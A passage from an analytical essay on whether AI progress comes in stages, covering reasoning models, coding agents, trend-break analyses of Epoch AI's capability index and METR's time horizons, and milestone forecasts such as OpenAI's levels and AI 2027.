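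Better models later made much of this engineering unnecessary. In 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code that gives the model a command line and little else. On a set of 500 checked problems, it solved about 22% with GPT-4o and 65% with GPT-5. Changing the model therefore added more than 40 points, compared with 7 for the better commands in 2024. The two results come from different sets of problems, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its RL. Still, they suggest that most of the progress in coding agents came from the models.

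Reasoning training alone accounts for only part of that. DeepSeek's R1 scored about twice as high on AIME as DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, but it solved 49.2% of the same 500 software problems, against 42.0% for V3. The researchers ran both models through Agentless because R1 could not use tools. Guo and colleagues expected to add tool use in the next version, since they thought an RL environment for it would not be hard to build.

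### RL with tools

An RL environment for software might contain a copy of a program with a known fault. The model issues a command, the environment runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. When the model ends its attempt, the environment runs the tests and gives a reward if they pass. Researchers repeat this many times for each task, and many systems compare the attempts using a formula close to DeepSeek's. The chess experiment has the same structure on a small scale. The environment answers each move with the opponent's reply, and the model earns a reward only if every move in the solution is correct.

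OpenAI's deep research, a product released in February 2025, searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI says it trained the underlying model on tasks that required a browser and programming tools, using the same RL methods as for o1. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) lists other work that has extended RL on checkable results beyond mathematics to search and tool use. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported training its V3.2 model for agent work in more than 1,800 environments.

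The best evidence that such training matters comes from experiments that keep the scaffold and the starting model fixed. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev and colleagues (2025) began with an open model that solved 11% of the 500 software problems. Fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts, mainly to teach it to follow instructions and use the right format, raised this to 20%, and RL then raised it to 39%. Learning the format accounted for less than a third of the total improvement, though it explained much of the early gain in Du and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

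Long tasks create problems that a mathematics question doesn't. A single reward at the end can't show which of 50 commands helped, so training may reinforce a bad decision in an attempt that succeeded anyway. Each attempt also takes longer, and the laboratory has to run thousands of separate computers for the model to work on. These are serious engineering problems, but the model still learns by the same principle.

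Multi-agent systems have depended less on training. An August 2025 summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes many of them as based on "fancy prompts" and predicts that developers will start to train agents to cooperate.

### When the agent stage began

The technique, the label and the useful product arrived at very different times. The label "agent", for example, was standard in AI textbooks by 1995, long before language models could act as agents.

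| | Reasoning models | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Early technique | 2021–2022: scratchpads, chain-of-thought prompts, STaR | 2021: WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to use a text browser; 2022: ReAct, a prompt that alternates reasoning and actions |
| Label becomes popular | September 2024: o1-preview | 2023: AutoGPT; 2024: vendors such as Salesforce |
| RL on checkable results | 2024: o1; January 2025: R1 | 2025: deep research, then coding agents |
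| Widely useful product | Late 2024 to early 2025 | Late 2025, for many programmers |

The last date comes mostly from users. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents basically didn't work until December 2025. Willison also saw a turning point around November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed in December. He said the models had improved incrementally until they reached a point where they could handle much harder coding problems.

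No equally sudden change of method is publicly known from those weeks. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had been available since February 2025, so the basic scaffold was not new either. With mini-SWE-agent, the best scores rose from about 65% with GPT-5 in August to about 74% with Opus 4.5 in November. This solid but not transformative improvement fits the idea that a modest fall in errors can turn an unreliable tool into one people trust with long tasks. Users' reports are good evidence of when agents became useful to programmers, but not of when the training changed. Agents have since taken on much larger jobs. Genewein and colleagues cite one that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

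### Are they turning points in method?

The table applies four of the tests for a turning point, leaving out the one that depends on trends over time.

| Test | Reasoning models | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Yes: large-scale RL on checkable answers | Partly: the same kind of RL, with tools and longer tasks |
| Matching | Probably, in mathematics, science and programming; not on every task | Yes against chatbots; less clear against reasoning models given a good scaffold |
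| Skills | Rivals adopted it; skill in building checkable tasks gained value | Rivals adopted it; some skill in designing scaffolds lost value |
| Dating | Yes: research papers describe the method | No single date: technique, label and product are years apart |

Reasoning models do well enough on these tests to count as a turning point in method. The recipe test gives the least clear result, because laboratories changed several things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier RL, more compute for each answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, so the line between reasoning models and others isn't perfectly clear. On the matching test, Epoch AI's range includes a gain of 1, which means no improvement, but its central estimate of 10 and the failure of repeated attempts to rescue GPT-4o favour a real change. On the skills test, DeepSeek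 published a similar method within months of o1, and other leading laboratories soon had reasoning models too. Knowledge of pretraining remained valuable, because RL still needs a good base model.

Agents are less clearly a separate stage of method than reasoning models are. They differ greatly from chatbots in what they can do, but most of what was new in their training extends the method behind reasoning models to longer tasks with tools. The rest is mainly the engineering of environments and scaffolds. Gartner's complaint about "agent washing" suggests that many products sold as agents in 2025 lacked even this engineering.

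It still makes sense that agents came second, because RL on long tasks is inefficient until a model is fairly capable, and reasoning training was one way to make models capable enough. If a model succeeds at a long task only 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success, and under DeepSeek's formula the model will learn nothing from those groups. At a success rate of 20%, less than 3% of groups will contain no success.

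## Whether measured progress sped up

Measured progress very probably sped up during 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. The change roughly coincides with the release of the first reasoning models, although some estimates place it several months earlier. A further speed-up since late 2025 is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from inside one company, which has kept much of that evidence secret.

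Few tests cover enough years to show a trend break, so nearly all the evidence on whether progress sped up comes from two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The time horizon comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.

### How the two measures work

No single benchmark stays informative for long, so the ECI combines many of them using item-response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are at the same time. For a similar index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI gives the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

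*pᵢⱼ* = σ(*aⱼ*(*θᵢ* − *bⱼ*))

*θᵢ* is the model's ability, *bⱼ* is the question's difficulty, and *aⱼ* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ converts any number into a probability, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results. Researchers can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' results connect the tests.

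Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The scale is convenient for comparing rates of progress, but a reader can't tell from a score of 150 what a model can do.

METR's time horizon uses similar statistics and ties ability to something more familiar, the time a task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that scores the result. Professional engineers try each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurements and used an expert's figure. Each AI model then tries the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to its successes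 and failures:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

In this formula, *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. If *α* is 3.6 and *β* is 0.6, the model completes 86% of 8-minute tasks, 50% of 64-minute tasks and 14% of 512-minute tasks, so its time horizon is 64 minutes. METR ignores how long the AI takes, so the model may have spent two minutes or two hours on a 64-minute task.

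### One line or two

To look for a trend break, researchers plot each record-setting model's score against its release date. They fit one straight line to the points, then two lines that meet at whatever date gives the best fit. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have two more numbers to adjust, the second slope and the date of the bend. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for each extra number. Apart from a constant, it is

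BIC = *n* ln(*RSS*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

where *n* is the number of points, *k* is the number of fitted quantities, and *RSS* is the sum of the squared errors. Lower is better. With 17 points, each extra quantity costs about 2.8, so the second line has to improve the first term by more than 5.7 to be worth having.

Epoch AI applied this test to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a record on the ECI. The best-fitting single break was on April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The BIC was 50.4 for one line and 47.0 for two, which corresponds to odds of nearly six to one in favour of the break.

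The evidence for a speed-up is good but not overwhelming. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one on BIC (a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters) about 80% of the time, and the 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. BIC may somewhat overstate the case for two lines, because it penalizes the date of the change as one ordinary parameter even though the analysis chose the best of 5,000 possible dates.

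Epoch AI compared a two-line fit only with a single line, not with a smooth curve that bends upwards. This gap matters more for the question of stages, because progress that accelerates a little every month has no boundary at which a new stage could begin.

### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a study that did include smooth curves. It fitted eight shapes to four measures of capability. The shapes ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The others were a line with a possible bend, several kinds of accelerating curve, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

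For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores of models up to June 2024, used it to predict the scores of models from the next six months, and measured the error. It then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. This is a harder test than BIC, because a flexible curve that fits every fluctuation in the old data usually predicts new data badly.

Separate trend lines for reasoning and other models did best overall on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and the mathematics index. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance, then a slope roughly two to three times steeper. The result held across four ways of choosing which models to include.

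The pair of lines has an advantage over the other curves because the researchers specified which models were reasoning models. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn the second line, since no reasoning model had yet come out. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sped up at a particular boundary.

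Later data support the boundary somewhat. Using scores from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for reasoning models had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared, while the record for other models had risen by 6 points a year. If progress had been accelerating smoothly, the line for reasoning models should have bent visibly upward over those nearly two years. The two lines are also about 4.7 points apart in September 2024. This gap is the one-off jump, and it equals about nine months of progress at the older rate.

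On the fourth measure in the April study, WeirdML, a single straight line with no break fitted the results best. WeirdML tests models on writing machine-learning code, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning (RL) at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is very little for detecting a change of slope.

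Epoch AI warns that the three measures with a break are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Both fields suit RL on checkable answers, and developers have deliberately worked on them. The three measures probably share some tests and certainly share many models, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Mertens and colleagues surveyed office tasks and found no visible break in late 2024, which is a reason to take Epoch AI's warning seriously.

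### A break that comes too early

A speedup in April 2024 is five months too early for o1-preview to have caused it. Epoch AI's 90% range for the date runs from March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024, so even the latest date in it is more than three weeks before the model's release.

METR's data are no clearer. Epoch AI's fit to the time horizons finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would be consistent with reasoning models having caused it. But when METR's records are refitted many times, leaving out some points at random each time, the median estimate for the start of the acceleration is late April 2024, and 95% of the estimates fall before the middle of May. Several models without reasoning training are also on the faster trend line. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview, though the margins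 of error overlap heavily.

The way researchers fit the lines may explain part of the puzzle. Both methods require the two lines to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump. Suppose Epoch AI's later finding is right, and there was a jump of 4.7 points in September 2024 followed by a slope steeper by about 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the older one about seven months earlier, in early February 2024. A method that requires the lines to meet will tend to put the bend near that date, even though nothing changed that month. A jump in September would therefore produce an estimate close to April 2024.

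This can't be the whole explanation, because models without reasoning training also improved faster in 2024. In Epoch AI's data, their highest score hardly changed, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then rose by 11 points over the next year. The average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. The flat year may partly be noise, since GPT-4's 90% range runs from about 121 to 130. And if GPT-4 was ahead of the trend, a return to the normal pace in 2024 would look like an acceleration.

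There are other candidate explanations:

- Training on human feedback came too early. OpenAI was already selling InstructGPT in January 2022.
- Total training compute is an unlikely cause, because its growth has been very even since 2010.
- Better training data, especially for programming, could have helped every developer at about the right time. It is difficult to test, because developers say little about their data.
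- RL on checkable answers may have been in use before anyone sold a reasoning model. DeepSeek published its version in February 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software tasks that some observers suspected such training.

The last of these explanations seems the most likely to account for both the early date and the concentration in mathematics and programming, though no laboratory has confirmed it for the models of early 2024. It would mean that the method changed gradually across several models, and that "reasoning model" became a label only once the models' written reasoning was long enough for customers to notice. It also implies that the faster trend may slow. RL started as a small part of the training budget, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute, but they cannot keep doing that once it takes up a large share.

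### How the choice of tasks changes the slope

A trend break is a change in slope, and the slope of the time horizon depends on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73, removed 15 that were faulty or easy to cheat on, and revised 53 others. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how these changes affected the horizon's estimated doubling time.

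| Models counted | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the old estimates for the three earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models had not changed, but on the new tasks the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the old and new results are not fully comparable.

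Estimates of the rate of progress depend on the period as much as on the tasks, and a few recent models can change them a great deal. In August 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought that a rapid expansion of RL might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. A few months later, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024, which now included the models of late 2025, was much shorter than either of his yearly figures.

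Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for these errors and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon doubles too, so the trend line moves up without getting steeper. The slope would be wrong only if the errors grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. METR has not published the data needed to check this, and it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

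Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, this assumption roughly held except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

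The leading models passed through that easy stretch between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, but it probably didn't create the break. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good measure of ability on this set of tasks, even where it is a poor guide to hours of human work. If so, a break in the published figures is a break in that ability.

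Horizons from other subjects can't simply go on the same chart. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculates horizons using a website of mathematical programming puzzles, warns that they depend on the choice of human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts available for each model.

### Was there a second break in 2026?

The first sign of a speedup came in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 raised the longest measured time horizon from about five hours to about 12. Cotra had predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95% range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that the model could not do. The bottom of that range is barely an improvement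 on Opus 4.5.

METR's original chart ended in May with Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate. He thinks this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A single jump would be hard to interpret anyway, because it could be the start of a faster trend or just one unusually large and expensive model that the rest of the industry then catches up with.

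Public scores on the ECI show no second break in the trend up to August. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, which leaves out Mythos Preview, the record rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, and no model had beaten it by mid-August. Over the whole period to mid-August, that is about 14 points a year, the same as the trend since the first reasoning models. The top score has since reached 173. Epoch AI's trend gives about 169 for early December, with a 90% range from 165 to 175, so the latest models are above the trend, but not far enough to establish a new one.

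The strongest case for a second break comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training and benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. That earlier period began at about the time of the first break, so this acceleration would be on top of the first.

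The main published figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is measurement error.

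METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Readers can't do much to check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Its conclusion deserves some weight, because METR took no payment and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but it is closer to expert testimony than to a published measurement.

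Anthropic had also set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold by July 15, though METR agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. Unlike most stage labels, such a threshold is announced before anyone reaches it, but it isn't much use to outsiders if the evidence for crossing it is secret.

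On November 20 METR published results for public models on a new set of longer and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. This is very fast, but it isn't clearly faster than before. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, while METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days. The estimates don't show a slowdown either, because the tasks differ. The 27-hour result is close to Cotra's prediction of 24 hours, which she had come to think was far too low, although she was predicting results on the old tasks.

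Models did less well when METR tried them on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But without comparable results from earlier years, nobody can tell whether progress on such work has sped up, and Epoch AI's caveat leaves the most doubt about this kind of work.

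Results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, are more encouraging about work outside benchmarks. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the human professional on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

Scores from two dates give only one rate of progress, so they can't show whether this apparent break was a speed-up. The rise also fits steady progress. The best agent's odds went from about 1 success for every 39 failures to about 7 for every 10, a 27-fold improvement. If the odds had improved just as fast in the previous year, the score in October 2024 would have been about 0.09%, or less than one project in a thousand. The index would then have shown almost no change for a year, followed by a large jump, even though the odds were improving at a constant rate. The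 rise does show that the gains have reached a good deal of paid work that no program can grade.

### Which stage each break fits

The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is strong for mathematics and programming. Of the named stages, reasoning models fit this speed-up best, because they account for the jump, the steeper slope and the concentration in subjects with checkable answers. The fit is imperfect, since some of the 2024 models that showed faster progress were not sold as reasoning models. Dating the stage from the start of reinforcement learning on checkable answers would probably be more accurate than dating it from o1-preview, but only the laboratories know when that training began.

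These data show no break at the launch of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's 90% range for the date of the bend starts three and a half months after the launch, and GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, had been on the index since March 2022. The series covers less than a year of models before the launch, so a small change could easily go undetected.

Agents didn't bring a clear break of their own in measured progress either. Programmers began to rely on them around the end of 2025, and public ECI scores stayed on the same trend line through that period and into the following summer. This fits the finding that agent training mostly extends the method behind reasoning models.

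Anthropic's acceleration begins in October 2025, about when it would if agents had caused it. But METR thinks other factors influenced the early part, so the timing is weak evidence. If AI deserves anywhere near 80% of the credit, though, agents would affect the trend mainly through the research they do for their developers. That would be a change in who builds the models, and it could speed up progress even if the training method stayed the same.

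## Ladders of levels and milestone forecasts

If stages describe something real, knowing the current stage should help a forecaster predict the next one better than extending a trend line would. A ladder of ability gives only the weak prediction that AI will reach the levels in order, while milestone forecasts also give dates.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented its five levels to employees at an all-hands meeting in July 2024. Bloomberg published them within days, and a company spokesperson described them to reporters. According to Axios, chatbots have "conversational language", reasoners have "human-level problem-solving", agents "can take actions", innovators "can aid in invention", and organizations can do the work of an organization. Executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes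 Level 2 as solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools.

Two months later OpenAI released o1-preview, and useful agents followed in 2025. The forecast's apparent success is little evidence that AI had to develop in that order, because OpenAI was partly predicting its own plans. In the same week as the forecast, Reuters reported that the company had a project called Strawberry, which aimed at reasoning, planning ahead and "deep research".

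Critics quickly objected to the vagueness. Axios suggested that OpenAI might only be replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" is about as hard to specify as AGI. Goldman pointed out that AGI appeared nowhere on the list, although a lot of money depended on it. OpenAI's board was responsible for deciding when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only earlier technology. She thought the vagueness might suit OpenAI.

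Another early criticism was that the top levels describe superintelligence rather than human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues informally define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, which is close to OpenAI's Level 5. But a corner shop is also an organisation, and people can run one without inventing anything or holding a doctorate, so Level 5 could be easier than Level 4 or much harder, depending on the organisation. The levels seem to describe different uses of AI more than increasing amounts of one ability.

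### Levels that a system can fail

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" has firmer cut-offs because it compares systems with skilled adults. It also grades performance separately from generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scheme to the levels of driving automation, because each level can come with its own tests, risks and ways of working with people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the general systems of 2024 were still "Emerging", below the median skilled adult.

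Later work has mostly made the scheme less like a single ladder. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that it treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of generality instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026 by a Google DeepMind team that included Morris, went further. It builds on the levels but would give each system a profile across ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. The score for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. For professional work, this is an easier comparison than one with skilled adults. Nobody can draw up a full profile yet, because several faculties, including learning and attention, lack good tests.

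*A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses ten areas of ability, but combines them into one percentage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a "jagged" profile that was strong on knowledge and very weak on long-term memory. A percentage records progress without anyone having to define where a stage begins.

### Did the levels arrive in order?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This easily counts as aiding in invention, yet in the same month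 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed almost 59% of its freelance projects.

Whether AI progress has followed the order of OpenAI's levels depends on how strictly one reads their definitions. For each level, the table shows the first system in this history that fits the literal wording, alongside a more demanding reading.

| Level | Literal reading | Demanding reading, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
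| Chatbots | 2022: ChatGPT | Reached |
| Reasoners | 2024: o1 | Reached in mathematics, at least |
| Agents | 2021: WebGPT, which used a browser | Unfinished: most freelance projects still fail |
| Innovators | 2025: AlphaEvolve, which found faster ways to multiply matrices | Reached in mathematics |
| Organizations | None | Not reached |

If the levels are read literally, agents came before chatbots and reasoners. On the demanding reading, AI reached the fourth level, at least in mathematics, while the third was unfinished. The order is wrong on both readings, but the ladder still has some value. A proof of 17 million lines presumably took a great deal of work in many steps, so some ability to act probably does have to come before this kind of invention.

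The best defence of a ladder is that its levels should describe typical performance, and that a single proof shows only the best. Suppose a system reaches the 99.9th percentile of skilled adults at proving theorems, the 95th at programming, the 70th at data analysis, the 40th at design and the 5th at devising new tests. DeepMind's scale would call it a Virtuoso by its best result and Competent by the standard of most tasks. By its worst result it would be merely Emerging. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) chooses the strictest rule. If *F*(*π*, *B*) is the score of agent *π* on a set of tests *B*, its score for a family of abilities *f* is

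*F*_f(*π*) = the lowest value of *F*(*π*, *B*) over all sets of tests *B* for that family

The agent reaches a level only if its score passes that level's threshold in every family, so an excellent score on proofs can't make up for a poor one on memory.

Real systems are about as uneven as the invented one. In November OpenAI estimated that its coding agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Models also did poorly on METR's tests of judgement, and Sayash Kapoor said this weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America.

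This defence works, but it makes the ladder much less useful for prediction. If an "innovator" must be inventive across most fields, the Riemann proof doesn't contradict the ladder's order. Under that definition, though, a forecaster who relied on the ladder would have had no warning of the proof, which was one of the most important things AI did that year.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

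Milestone forecasts usually concern AI research, because automating it could speed up everything else. In the best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

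The same group, the AI Futures Project, now uses a mathematical model. First AI automates coding, then it acquires "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments, and then better AI researchers build better AI. The group's main milestones have unusually concrete definitions:

- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
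- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last milestone is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people. No company will actually have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so outsiders would have to infer that a milestone had been reached. The definitions are still better than "systems that can take actions", because people who disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone would at least mean the same thing by it.

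To date the first milestone, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, suggest a simple method. Let *U* be the uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. If *U* − 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

*D* × log₂((*U*_AC − 1)/(*U* − 1)) months

where *U*_AC is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that *U* was 2, *D* was 5 months and *U*_AC was 20. That gives 21 months, or May 2028.

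The forecast's weak point is its figure for the present uplift. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 in a survey, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought its figures were too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 moves the date to autumn 2027, and 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

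The forecasts have moved a great deal this year, as the table shows. The first three rows give median dates for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, likely in 2027 | The same |

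The forecasts had moved later in 2025, when Lifland's median for AI at the level of top experts went from 2033 to 2035. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the shift to earlier dates mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is a reasonable response to evidence, but it shows how much judgement goes into linking a milestone to anything measurable. By August the group thought this method had "huge weaknesses", because it isn't clear that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

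The November change came mainly from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated a twofold speed-up, with perhaps 80% of it due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by then had been less than 4%. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

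In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation, that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. If so, the group has mistaken the delayed effect of an old stage for the start of a new one. METR's staff, who saw internal evidence, judged otherwise, but a forecast that moves by years shouldn't depend so heavily on one redacted report.

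AI 2027 has also been too fast in one respect and too slow in another. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Yet by November the group judged AI's effect on research to be five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true if AI speeds up research at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed. In that case, the stages may be sensible, but the scenario is wrong about the link between them, which forecasters need most.

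In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" on schedule and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so OpenAI could claim the milestone even though, the following month, its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help.

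### Forecasting from a trend line

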